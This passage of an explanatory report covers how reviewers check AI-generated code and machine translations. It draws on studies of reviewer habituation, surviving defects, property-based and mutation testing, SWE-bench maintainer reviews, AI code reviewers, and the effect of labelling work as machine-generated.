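The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because careless reviewers also merge changes. Reverts are better evidence, but a missed defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that whole change.

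The shipping error may well not lead to a revert. A customer who pays €4.90 for shipping on an order of exactly €100 may never complain. If one does, a developer will probably correct the comparison and leave the rest of the change in place.

In an invented example, reviewers start to miss 60% of defects instead of 40%, and AI makes small corrections so quick that developers revert fewer changes:

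| Per 1,000 changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defects written | 200 | 200 |
| Missed in review | 80 | 120 |
| Noticed later (25%) | 20 | 30 |
| Undone by a revert | 10 (half) | 10 (a third) |

The revert rate stays at 1% even though 50% more defects get through. It could also stay at 1% if AI wrote half as many defects and reviewers missed twice the share, but then the product would be no worse than before.

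He and colleagues also found that in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This test leaves out fixes by the author's colleagues and defects that take longer to surface. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall, but the data don't show whether the fixes corrected old defects or new ones. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they do not rule out a slower decline.

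### Whether reviewers become less careful with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents, programs that can write and submit code changes themselves, over about seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

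Yu and colleagues think reviewers had got used to harmless changes and begun to approve them by reflex. But developers also updated the agents during those months, and the study did not measure code quality. Careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the code had fewer defects. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) finds that the effect remains after accounting for the date and size of the change, but neither measures code quality.

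Another analysis, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), found that oversight had increased. More than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but only about 14% had none by early 2026, similar to the rate for human-written ones. These figures measure only whether someone reviewed a change, so the reviews themselves could still have become more lenient.

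Agents' pull requests receive more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer doesn't. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the change.

Other repository studies are just as hard to reconcile. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that people reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors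 caused it.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster than human ones, but pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when AI had written the code. The extra discussion could mean that reviewers looked more closely or that the code was worse.

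### Issues that stay in the code

In *The AI Code Review Trap*, Pan cites as evidence that reviewers miss defects the widely repeated figure that 24.2% of the issues AI introduces are still in the latest version of the code. The figure appears to come from an earlier version of *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026). The current version reports 22.7%, or 105,364 of 464,900 issues.

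Liu and colleagues examined 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) made by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran static analysis, which inspects code without running it, on the files before and after each commit. If a new warning appeared on a line the commit had changed, they counted it as an issue the AI had introduced. They then checked whether each issue was still in the latest version.

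| Type of issue | Share of issues introduced | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code smell (harder to maintain) | 89.3% | An unused variable |
| Correctness | 6.0% | A name the program never defines |
| Security | 4.7% | A file path that an attacker could manipulate |

The 22.7% doesn't measure how often reviewers miss issues, because most of the issues are untidy code that a reviewer might see and reasonably accept, and some commits may never have had a human review. When two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues, about one in seven was a false alarm. There is also no comparison with human-written code, whose issues may survive just as often. Static analysis can't detect mistakes like the €100 error, where the code is valid but contradicts the shop's requirement.

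The study shows that some plain errors get into projects. In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, and the faulty code stayed there for more than three weeks. In the Firecrawl project, an undefined variable that crashed one function stayed for 42 days. Running those lines would have exposed both errors. Liu and colleagues also found that AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, although they removed slightly more code smells than they added.

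### What reviewers write about the work

Agarwal and colleagues also analysed what practitioners write about reviewing AI-generated code. They collected 38,709 Reddit threads and web articles, then used an LLM to label a random sample of 3,100, mostly by topic and claim. The researchers themselves used the results to build a theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

A common complaint is that agents write code faster than people can review it. Some worry that developers will no longer understand their own programs, or will burn out from reviewing code instead of writing it. Others think AI can take over the review entirely. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that AI can make software better or worse, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises its reviews.

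These accounts can help decide what to test, but they can't be used to estimate how often reviewers miss defects, because reviewers can't report defects they never noticed. People who post about AI are also likely to have strong opinions, some articles come from companies that sell review tools, and AI may have written some of the texts.

### Tidy code, missing intent and lack of time

Reviewers may miss defects in AI-generated code because they take messy code as a sign of carelessness and AI-generated code looks tidy, but the evidence for this explanation is mixed. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that AI-generated code was simpler than human-written code but had more high-risk security vulnerabilities. It also had more unused parts and leftover debugging code, which could make a reviewer suspicious. The students in Wen and colleagues' study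 accepted more wrong programs even though the code was less readable, so tidiness did not mislead them. Researchers could test the explanation by planting the same defect in a tidy and a messy version of one function.

Reviewers may also miss defects because they don't know what the author intended. A colleague can explain why they wrote a line, but a developer who submits an agent's code may not know why it was written that way. The evidence for this is indirect. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging and received more comments, but they didn't need more rounds of revision. Some of those comments could have been questions about the code's purpose, but the researchers did not classify them. Missing intent can't explain the results of Wen and colleagues, because their students had a full description of each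 problem. Missing intent should matter most for errors such as the one at €100.

The best-supported explanation is that reviewers have less time for each change, since He and colleagues measured the growing load directly. There is also some evidence that time affects what people find. In the user-registration experiment, Braz and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the review were significantly more likely to notice the password in the log, though better reviewers may have chosen to take longer. Time made no significant difference for MD5, which makes sense because someone who doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe won't learn it by spending longer on the code.

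Extra time doesn't help people who lack the necessary knowledge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors with Python experience looked for bugs that others had inserted into code. They spent a median of 50 minutes on each task but caught far fewer bugs than AI critics did, and sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge they needed. Telling people what to look for may be a more efficient remedy than giving them more time. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, doing so raised the share of participants who found the password in the log from 3% to 46%, and adding a checklist brought no further gain.

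### Translation findings with no counterpart in code

None of these studies gave people two versions of the same program, one from a weaker model and one from a better model, and counted the defects they missed in each, as Yamada did with two machine translations. Wen and colleagues came closest, but their students judged whether whole programs were right or wrong and did not have to find each defect.

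The eye-tracking studies also did not compare how people read the same line of code with and without an error, as Vardaro and colleagues did with translated sentences. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, logical errors made no difference to the total time people spent reviewing code, but people may still have looked longer at a faulty line.

Research on post-editese has no direct equivalent in code review either, because reviewers seldom rewrite the draft. A developer who edits an assistant's draft before opening a pull request is more like a post-editor. Researchers could compare such drafts with the submitted code to see how much of the AI's approach survives, but the studies here looked only at code after submission or at unedited drafts.

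The best-supported advice for post-editors is to compare every sentence with its source, but this is also hard to apply to code. A reviewer can check that the code meets each requirement, but one requirement may affect many files, and some lines don't correspond to any requirement. For example, a request to let users register would probably not mention the error log where Braz and colleagues hid the password.

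## Using tests and tools to review AI-generated code

Reviewers can test AI-generated code as well as read it, but a test needs an expected result. If reviewers take that result from the code itself, the test will pass even when the code is wrong. They should therefore decide what the program ought to do before they read the code.

### The review step by step

1. **State the required behaviour before reading the code.** Write down some inputs and the results they should give, including awkward cases such as an empty list or an amount exactly on a limit.
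2. **Write tests from that description.** If the change already has tests, check their expected results against it.
3. **Run the tests.**
4. **Read the tests as critically as the code.** The same assistant may have written both.
5. **Run static analysis.**
6. **Read the parts that no test covers.**

None of the studies below tested the whole sequence. The argument for its first step is that people who have already read the code may mistake what it does for what it should do. Machine drafts influence post-editors' wording in a similar way, but it is only a guess that the same happens with code.

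### A phone bill that is one cent short

In an invented example, a phone company charges fractions of a cent per call. A bill should add up the charges and then round the total to the nearest cent. An AI assistant writes:

```
def bill_total(charges):
    total = 0
    for charge in charges:
        total += round(charge, 2)
    return round(total, 2)
```

The function rounds both the individual charges and the total to two decimal places. Three calls at €0.333 cost €0.999, so the bill should be €1.00, but the function rounds each charge to €0.33 and returns €0.99. For 1,000 such calls, it would bill €330 instead of €333. Some businesses do round every line of a bill, so a reviewer who doesn't know the requirement has no reason to object.

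The developer now asks the assistant for tests. If the assistant works out the expected results from the code, it will write that three calls at €0.333 should cost €0.99, and the test will pass. It may add a test with calls at €1.50 and €2.25, which also passes because neither charge needs rounding. A reviewer who works out the result from the requirement expects €1.00, and a test for that amount fails. Deleting the rounding inside the loop corrects the function.

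### Property-based testing

An ordinary test checks one input. In property-based testing, the reviewer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. The rule for the phone bill is:

**bill total = sum of the unrounded charges, rounded to the nearest cent**

If the charges have three random decimals, about a third of lists of three charges break this rule, so ten random lists would expose the error about 98% of the time. Many tools then simplify the input that failed. They might reduce a long list to two calls at €0.003 each, which should cost €0.01 together but come to €0.00.

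This rule is almost a second version of the function, so a reviewer who misunderstood the requirement would get both wrong. A looser rule can also catch the fault. The bill should never differ from the exact sum by more than half a cent, but the faulty bill of €0.99 is 0.9 cents below the exact sum of €0.999. Other correct rules would miss the fault. For example, the order of the calls shouldn't affect the bill, and it doesn't in the faulty function.

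### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing one comparison with another, and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, they don't detect the change. In the earlier shipping function, the tool could replace "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The tests with orders of €50 and €150 would still pass, showing the reviewer that no test covers an order of exactly €100.

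For the phone bill, the tool might delete the rounding inside the loop:

| Test | Function as generated | Rounding in the loop deleted |
|---|---|---|
| €1.50 and €2.25 should give €3.75 | Passes | Passes |
| Three calls at €0.333 should give €0.99 (from the code) | Passes | Fails |
| Three calls at €0.333 should give €1.00 (from the requirement) | Fails | Passes |

If the first test is the only one, deleting the rounding does not change the result. The reviewer learns that no test depends on the rounding and may ask why it is there. Adding the second test improves the mutation score because that test fails when the code changes, but its expected result is wrong and would get in the way of correcting the code. A high mutation score therefore means that the tests detect changes to the code, but the original code may still be wrong.

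### Static analysis and untested code

Static analysis finds errors that follow recognisable patterns, such as using a name the program never defines. Kamalı and colleagues report that Google resolved over 1,000 issues after adding FindBugs, an analysis tool, to its code reviews. Google and Facebook later built their own tools, Tricorder and Infer, into the pages where developers review changes. These tools take reviewers little effort to run, and they could have caught the undefined names that Liu and colleagues found in AI-assisted projects. Static analysis would not normally catch the error in the phone bill, because the code is valid with or without the extra rounding.

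A coverage tool lists the lines that the tests never run, which often handle rare failures. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, for example, the code logged the password only after a database error, which ordinary tests would probably not trigger.

If many lines lack tests, the reviewer should start with those where a bug could do the most harm. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 106 people were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first.

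Code can have full coverage and still be wrong. The test with €1.50 and €2.25 runs every line of the billing function and still misses the error. Coverage tools also can't detect missing code, such as a discount the assistant left out.

### Reading the tests first

Some developers recommend reading the tests before the program because tests show what a change is supposed to do. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues tried this in *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019) with 92 people, mostly professional developers. Each person reviewed one or two changes to a Java game. The flaws in these changes were mostly planted bugs, along with some maintainability problems such as misleading names. Participants read and commented on the code in a browser tool, so the experiment covered reading the tests rather than running them.

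| Average | Tests shown first | Program shown first | Program only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in the program | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems found in the program | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs found in the tests | 40% | 17% | – |
| Maintainability problems found in the tests | 18% | 13% | – |
| Time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

People who saw the tests first found more than twice the share of bugs in the tests, but fewer maintainability problems in the program. Both differences were statistically significant. Reading the tests, whether before or after the program, did not significantly help people find bugs in the program.

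This trade-off may be worthwhile for AI-generated code when an assistant also wrote the tests, because a wrong expected result in a test can hide an error in the program. But people wrote the code in this experiment, and participants reviewed one of only two changes. What they found depended strongly on which change they reviewed.

Spadini and colleagues also surveyed 103 developers. Only 18% always or almost always started reviews with the tests, while 40% never or almost never did. Many considered tests less important than the program, and some simply followed the order in which their review tool listed the files. Six said they started with the tests when the code was unfamiliar. AI-generated code is often unfamiliar even to the developer who submits it.

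Automation may make reviewers pay less attention to tests. Sun and colleagues (2026) partly repeated *When testing meets code review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) on GitHub projects. After projects adopted GitHub Actions, which can run tests automatically, reviewers less often discussed defects in the tests or ways to improve them. Perhaps they took a passing test as a sign that the test was sound.

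### Watching the code run

In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether seeing a program's values helps people judge AI suggestions. They built a Python editor that displays the values of variables beside each line and updates them whenever the code changes. Eight people used this editor, and nine used a version with an ordinary "Run" button. Fifteen of the 17 were students. Each participant had ten minutes and five AI suggestions to choose from for each of two tasks.

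In the first task, the program had to find the most frequent pair of letters in a text and, if there was a tie, choose the pair that came first alphabetically. None of the suggestions was correct. Three people without the live display submitted a wrong program that they believed was correct. One had not run it. The other two had tested only one suggestion and did not notice that the sample text contained a tie. One of these two had also relied on a code comment that described the program as resolving ties alphabetically.

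In the second task, calculating statistics from a table, three people without the live display ran out of time before they finished checking the suggestions. Nobody with the live display failed in either of these ways.

The difference was not statistically significant in either task. However, the six failures came from five of the nine people without the display, and none of the eight with it failed. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. This is still weak evidence, because it combines the two tasks after the results were known.

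In the statistics task, people with the live display also spent less of their time reading the suggestions (14%, compared with 30% for people without it), apparently because seeing the values replaced some of the reading. But a live display reveals a bug only if the reviewer runs the code on an input that triggers it. With charges of €1.50 and €2.25, for example, the values in the billing function would look normal.

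### What passing tests fail to show

Developers of AI models often measure coding ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model writes a change to resolve each issue, and the change counts as a success if it passes tests from the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these results with the judgement of the projects' maintainers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-generated changes without telling them who or what had written each one.

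The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had already merged. For example, a 34% acceptance rate for the AI changes would be adjusted to 50%.

The tests were too lenient for this purpose. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, which behavioural tests aren't meant to detect. The models had only one attempt and could not respond to comments. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

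A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found the same kind of error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two other projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then examined 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but one still had missing or incorrect core functionality, and none of the four included adequate new tests. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a change that had passed.

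Tests can also reject correct code. According to The Decoder's news article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed in February 2026. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, which amounts to at least 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's problems were flawed.

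METR had found little sign of tests that were too strict. Its maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and found valid changes for only one of the issues. But METR and OpenAI examined different things. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up. It also looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, whereas METR counted correct solutions that the tests had rejected.

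Reviewers should question failing tests as well as passing ones. A test for a phone bill function might check for a particular error message that the requirements don't specify, so a correct function would fail it. Such faults are easy to overlook. People checked the problems in SWE-bench Verified specifically to remove tests that would reject valid solutions, but many evidently remained.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

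AI agents can also review code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of how well they do it. The benchmark contains 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects, and each change introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had pointed out about half of the bugs before the change was merged, and people noticed the rest only afterwards. The agents reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug, and three language models judged whether the agents' comments identified it.

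| Bugs identified in the first five comments | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed by people before merging | 59.1% | 79.6% |
| Noticed by people only after merging | 36.4% | 64.2% |
| All | 47.7% | 71.9% |

Opus 5 was the best model tested. According to Yang and colleagues, the improvement from Opus 4.6 came between February and July 2026. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

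Yang and colleagues also state that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. Neither figure measures how well people review, because the researchers built the benchmark so that half of its bugs were ones reviewers had already caught. The 82.1% is that half plus the 64.2% of the other half that the best agent found. The 64.2% is more useful, because it shows that an agent can find many of the bugs that get past a project's existing checks.

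Bug detection fell by up to 25.5% when the agents reviewed 800 further changes from two large company repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs in these changes were visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop in detection. The models may also have seen some of the open-source bugs and their fixes in training, which would inflate the open-source results.

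The agents rarely ran the code they were reviewing. Running code made up only 8% of their steps, while reading and searching made up 75%. They opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so when they missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file but failed to recognise the error.

Sometimes the code's description misled the models. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request both described the intended behaviour, which the code did not implement. One participant in Ferdowsi and colleagues' study made the same kind of mistake. A comment in the billing function such as "round each charge to avoid rounding errors" could mislead a person or an agent, but it would not affect a test that expects €1.00.

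The benchmark does not measure false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and Yang and colleagues checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared comments from the much older ChatGPT-4 on 240 pull requests with those of human reviewers. ChatGPT-4 found only 10% of the issues that the reviewers had raised, but about 40% of its additional comments pointed to meaningful problems, which someone still had to separate from the rest.

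Reviewers can make this sorting easier by asking the agent for a test that fails because of the bug it claims to have found. They can then run the test to confirm that the code doesn't produce the expected result, and only have to decide whether that result follows from the requirement.

### How an AI review affects the human reviewer

An AI review can also change where people look. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Tufano and colleagues in which 29 developers reviewed short Java or Python programs with planted issues, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. Reviewers started with no AI review, a review by GPT-4, or a complete list of the planted issues, which the researchers had written but presented as AI-generated. Each condition had 24 reviews.

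| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (typical review) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on (all reviews) | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

Reviewers who started with GPT-4's comments reported more issues, but no more of the issues planted in the code. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, and the other issues GPT-4 had raised averaged 1.6. Tufano and colleagues therefore conclude that the AI reviews helped people find more low-severity issues, but not more high-severity ones. The AI reviews also saved no time, because reviewers had to read and check the comments.

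GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and reviewers added few others. If reviewers had first found half of the issues themselves and then read GPT-4's list, they would have ended up with about 71%, assuming GPT-4 was as likely to list an issue they had missed as one they had found. The true figure would probably be lower, because some issues are hard for both GPT-4 and reviewers to find. But the gap between 50% and 71% suggests that GPT-4's comments drew reviewers' attention away from the rest of the code, much as error highlights might in a translation.

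The experiment was small, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Reviewers given the complete list kept nearly all the correct findings, so a more thorough AI review should lead to a better result. An agent that finds 72% of bugs would help more than GPT-4 did, even if reviewers added nothing to its findings. But in that case they would miss the other 28%, which could include errors that only the team knows enough to catch.

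Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before reading the AI's comments. They did not test this order, and it would take longer than relying on the AI. A team may reasonably decide that an agent's review is enough for a change that could do little harm. Yang and colleagues accept review without people only for narrow changes of this kind.

The developer could instead run the agent before opening the pull request and fix the problems it finds. The reviewer would then see better code, without the agent's comments steering their attention. The remaining bugs would probably be harder to find on average, just as the errors that remain in better machine translations are.

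## Whether to tell reviewers that the work is machine-generated

A label such as "machine translation" or "AI-generated" may lead reviewers to spend more effort on a draft, make them more willing to change or reject it, or help them find its errors. Any of these effects can occur without the others. A post-editor who distrusts machines might read the trial report twice and rewrite 20 acceptable sentences, but leave "The drug relieved the symptoms" uncorrected where the German means the opposite.

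In the few experiments that gave people the same translation with different labels, labeling it as machine translation did not reliably help them correct errors. In one, professionals improved a machine translation most when they thought a person had written it. Reviewers probably benefit more from specific information, such as what someone has already checked, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

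### More suspicion or better judgement

In an invented example, a translation has 200 segments, ten of which contain an error. Without a label, a reviewer corrects six errors and changes ten of the 190 correct segments. With the label "machine translation", she would correct eight errors but change 40 correct segments. The label may have helped her recognise errors, or she may be changing more segments whether or not they contain errors.

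Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. It uses a function z, where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. Discrimination, written d′, measures how well the reviewer tells wrong segments from correct ones:

**d′ = z(share of errors corrected) − z(share of correct segments changed)**

A d′ of 0 means that she changes correct segments as often as wrong ones. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant she is to change anything:

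**c = −½ × [z(share of errors corrected) + z(share of correct segments changed)]**

| | Errors corrected | Correct segments changed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6 of 10 | 10 of 190 | 1.87 | 0.68 |
| With the label | 8 of 10 | 40 of 190 | 1.65 | −0.02 |
| If the label only made her more suspicious | 8 of 10 | 29 of 190 | 1.87 | 0.09 |

With the label, she corrects two more errors but is worse at telling errors from correct segments. To show better judgement, she would have to correct eight errors while changing fewer than 29 correct segments.

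Ten errors are too few to be sure of this. If she had corrected nine with the label, d′ would have been 2.09, higher than without it.

The method also works on real results. In Vardaro and colleagues' experiment, the European Commission's translators changed 74% of mistranslated terms and 12% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. For register, they changed "wrong" and "right" words equally often, so d′ was about zero.

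The label can improve the translation even if it lowers discrimination. Suppose one in 20 needless changes introduces an error. The text then has 4.5 errors without the label (four missed and 0.5 introduced by 10 needless changes) and 4 with it (two missed and two introduced by 40). The label makes the text worse only if more than about one needless change in 15 introduces an error. In a trial report, 30 extra needless changes may be acceptable if reviewers also correct two more errors.

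Researchers also need to know why people changed a correct segment. A reviewer who replaces "alleviate" with "relieve" may just prefer the second word, so counting the change as a false alarm would overstate her suspicion.

### The same translation under two names

Scansani, Bernardini and colleagues (2019), in *Do translator trainees trust machine translation?*, gave 47 master's students the same English translation of two Italian course descriptions. A neural system had produced the translation, but the researchers told 24 of the students that a person had. The researchers had also made small edits so that half of the 60 sentences were correct and half needed a correction. Both groups had to deliver publishable text without editing more than necessary.

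| Changes per 100 words (estimated average) | Told it was human | Told it was machine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sentences | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Sentences that needed a correction | 25.4 | 23.6 |

Students who believed the text was machine-translated changed the correct sentences slightly more and the faulty ones slightly less. If real, this would suggest that they were worse at telling the two apart, but the differences were not statistically significant. The two groups also worked at similar speeds.

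These figures measure how much the students changed, not whether they corrected the errors. Scansani and colleagues looked closely at a few segments where the groups differed most. One read "Haloalkane reactions (metal reaction, elimination reaction)", but "reaction" should have been plural and the project's glossary required "alkyl halides". Fourteen of the 24 students who thought the translator was human spotted both problems, compared with eight of the 23 who thought it was a machine. A gap of this size could easily be due to chance, especially in a segment chosen because the groups differed.

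The experiment was also a poor test for errors like the missing "not". Three evaluators had found no sentence that failed to convey the meaning of the Italian, so the text probably contained no serious accuracy errors. And every student considered machine translation useful for translators, so they may have had little prejudice for a label to bring out.

*Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality?* (Li and Daems, 2025) summarises an experiment by Daems and Macken (2020) in which professionals reacted more strongly. Daems and Macken asked some translators to revise a human translation and others to post-edit a machine translation, but secretly gave some of each group the other kind of text. The translators made the most changes to machine translation that they believed was human, and these changes also improved quality the most. Li and Daems add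 that quality was higher in both misled groups, including the translators who post-edited human work, than in the correctly informed groups.

The machine translation result is the opposite of what one would expect if people were simply harsher on machines. The word "post-editing" may suggest keeping as much of the draft as possible, as *LangMark*'s instructions require. If so, the translators were responding to the job they thought they had, and a label that named the draft's origin without changing the job might not have had this effect. But this can't explain why the translators who post-edited human work also did well. Expectations about a job can also have the opposite effect. Zouhar and colleagues' revisers mostly received finished translations, and they barely changed the raw machine output mixed in with them.

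Li and Daems themselves studied 16 Chinese master's students, who revised one human and one machine translation into English without knowing which was which. Each translation had eight errors. The students guessed the origin correctly in 25 of 32 cases. The table shows their average scores, where 1 would mean that a student corrected every error and introduced none, with severe errors counting double:

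| Text and real origin | Students who thought it was human | Students who thought it was machine |
|---|---|---|
| News, machine | 0.29 (1 student) | 0.20 (7) |
| News, human | 0.20 (4) | 0.04 (4) |
| Literary, machine | 0.29 (2) | 0.30 (6) |
| Literary, human | 0.01 (8) | – |

For the news text, students did better when they thought the translator was human, whether or not they were right. This agrees only partly with Daems and Macken's experiment, where participants did better on both kinds of text when they were wrong about the translator. But one of the students' averages comes from a single student. The students also formed their beliefs by reading the translations, so those who mistook human work for a machine's may have been weaker revisers to begin with. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning labels at random, as Scansani and colleagues did in effect by telling each group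 a different story.

### Labels on individual segments

Translation software often labels each suggestion as an exact match, a partial match or machine translation. Teixeira (2011), in *Knowledge of Provenance and its Effects on Translation Performance*, suspected that such labels could explain why two earlier studies disagreed. In one, translators could see the labels, and machine translation took about as much effort as partial matches of 80–90%. In the other, by Guerberof Arenas, translators could not see the labels and did better with machine translation than with partial matches.

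In *Perceived vs. measured performance in the post-editing of suggestions from machine translation* (Teixeira, 2014), ten professionals at a company in Barcelona translated two English software texts of just over 500 words into Spanish, one with labels and one without. In each text, a quarter of the 28 suggestions were machine translations and the rest came from a translation memory. Two experienced reviewers marked the errors, counting two points for a mistranslation or omission and one for a slip such as a misspelling.

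| Average of the ten translators | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time per 100 words | 207 s | 214 s |
| Keystrokes per 100 characters of finished text | 21 | 13 |
| Error points per 100 words | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The labels made practically no difference to the errors, although nearly all the translators thought they had made the fewest with labels. Translators may have typed more in the labelled text only because they had to insert each suggestion themselves, whereas the unlabelled text came with the suggestions already in place.

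The averages could also hide effects that cancel out. One translator said that she read machine-translated sentences "from A to Z". Another said that when you're in a hurry, "you don't even look at" exact matches. If labels shift attention from exact matches to machine translation, people may catch more errors in the machine translation and fewer in the exact matches. Teixeira's thesis, *The impact of metadata on translator performance*, found that the effect of labels on time and typing depended on the type of suggestion.

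This shift makes sense if the exact matches are right, but Ford's professionals left most of the false ones uncorrected. A label that makes reviewers trust the text may therefore be more dangerous than one that makes them suspicious of it.

The translators still made assumptions about where the text came from when the labels were removed. Seven of the ten felt that they were revising text that another translator had already translated or checked. Two thought the unlabelled text contained more machine translation than the labelled text, although the share was the same in both. If a company withholds the origin of a text, its reviewers have to guess and may be wrong.

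### What else changes with the name of the job

At work, labeling a text as machine-generated often comes with a different procedure or rate of pay. In *Working with Pre-translated Texts*, Girletti (2024) studied the in-house language departments of Swiss companies. Linguists there said they approached human and machine translations differently, but they often read both in the same way, segment by segment.

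In real assignments, reviewers changed machine translations more often than human ones. This doesn't look like prejudice, because most of the changes were necessary and the share of optional changes was slightly higher for human translations. The machine translations may have needed more correction.

In a field experiment, Girletti found that more sentences needed correction after post-editing than after revision. Yet in most of the departments surveyed, nobody revised the post-edited text. Labeling a job as post-editing can therefore mean that a text with more remaining errors gets one fewer check.

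Labelling work as machine-translated can also leave people less time to check it. Girletti cites a report that post-editing pays 60–65% of the full translation rate, so translators have to work faster to earn the same, as they do with exact matches. A label might make a post-editor want to check more carefully while the lower rate makes that harder. None of the labelling experiments above varied pay.

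### What reviewers want to know about AI-authored code

Reviewers may put more effort into code when they know AI wrote it. The eye-tracking study in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* and the extra comments at He and colleagues' company both suggest this, although differences in the code could also explain the extra comments.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, nearly half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. Nine in ten said AI authorship changed what communication they expected from the contributor, and 74% said the change was moderate or significant.

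Respondents did not consider AI authorship in itself a reason to reject a change. They were more willing to review a change if it was limited in scope, had a clear purpose and came with evidence of testing beyond the project's automated checks. They also wanted a contributor who would answer questions and someone who would take responsibility for the code after merging. When these things are missing, reviewers are left with work that the researchers call "reviewability debt".

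The reviewer of the free-shipping function can't learn from the label "AI-generated" what the requirement is, whether the developer tried an order of exactly €100, or who will correct the function if a customer complains, and the reviewer would want to know all three.

The survey shows what reviewers say they do, and they may not notice their own prejudice. Straight after finishing the work, Teixeira's translators misjudged how labels had affected their errors. The respondents also chose to take part, so people with strong views about AI may be overrepresented.

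Some projects already require disclosure. Hora and Robbes, cited in the survey paper, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects they examined. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose them and 74% required human involvement. Chen and colleagues, also cited there, linked explicit AI policies to more disclosure and richer discussion in reviews. Projects that adopt such policies may already review more carefully, so the policies may not be the cause.

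### Arguments for and against disclosure

The strongest reason to disclose machine-generated work is accountability. A developer who submits a shipping function written by an AI assistant may not know why it uses "greater than", so a reviewer who knows where the code came from can ask for the requirement at the start.

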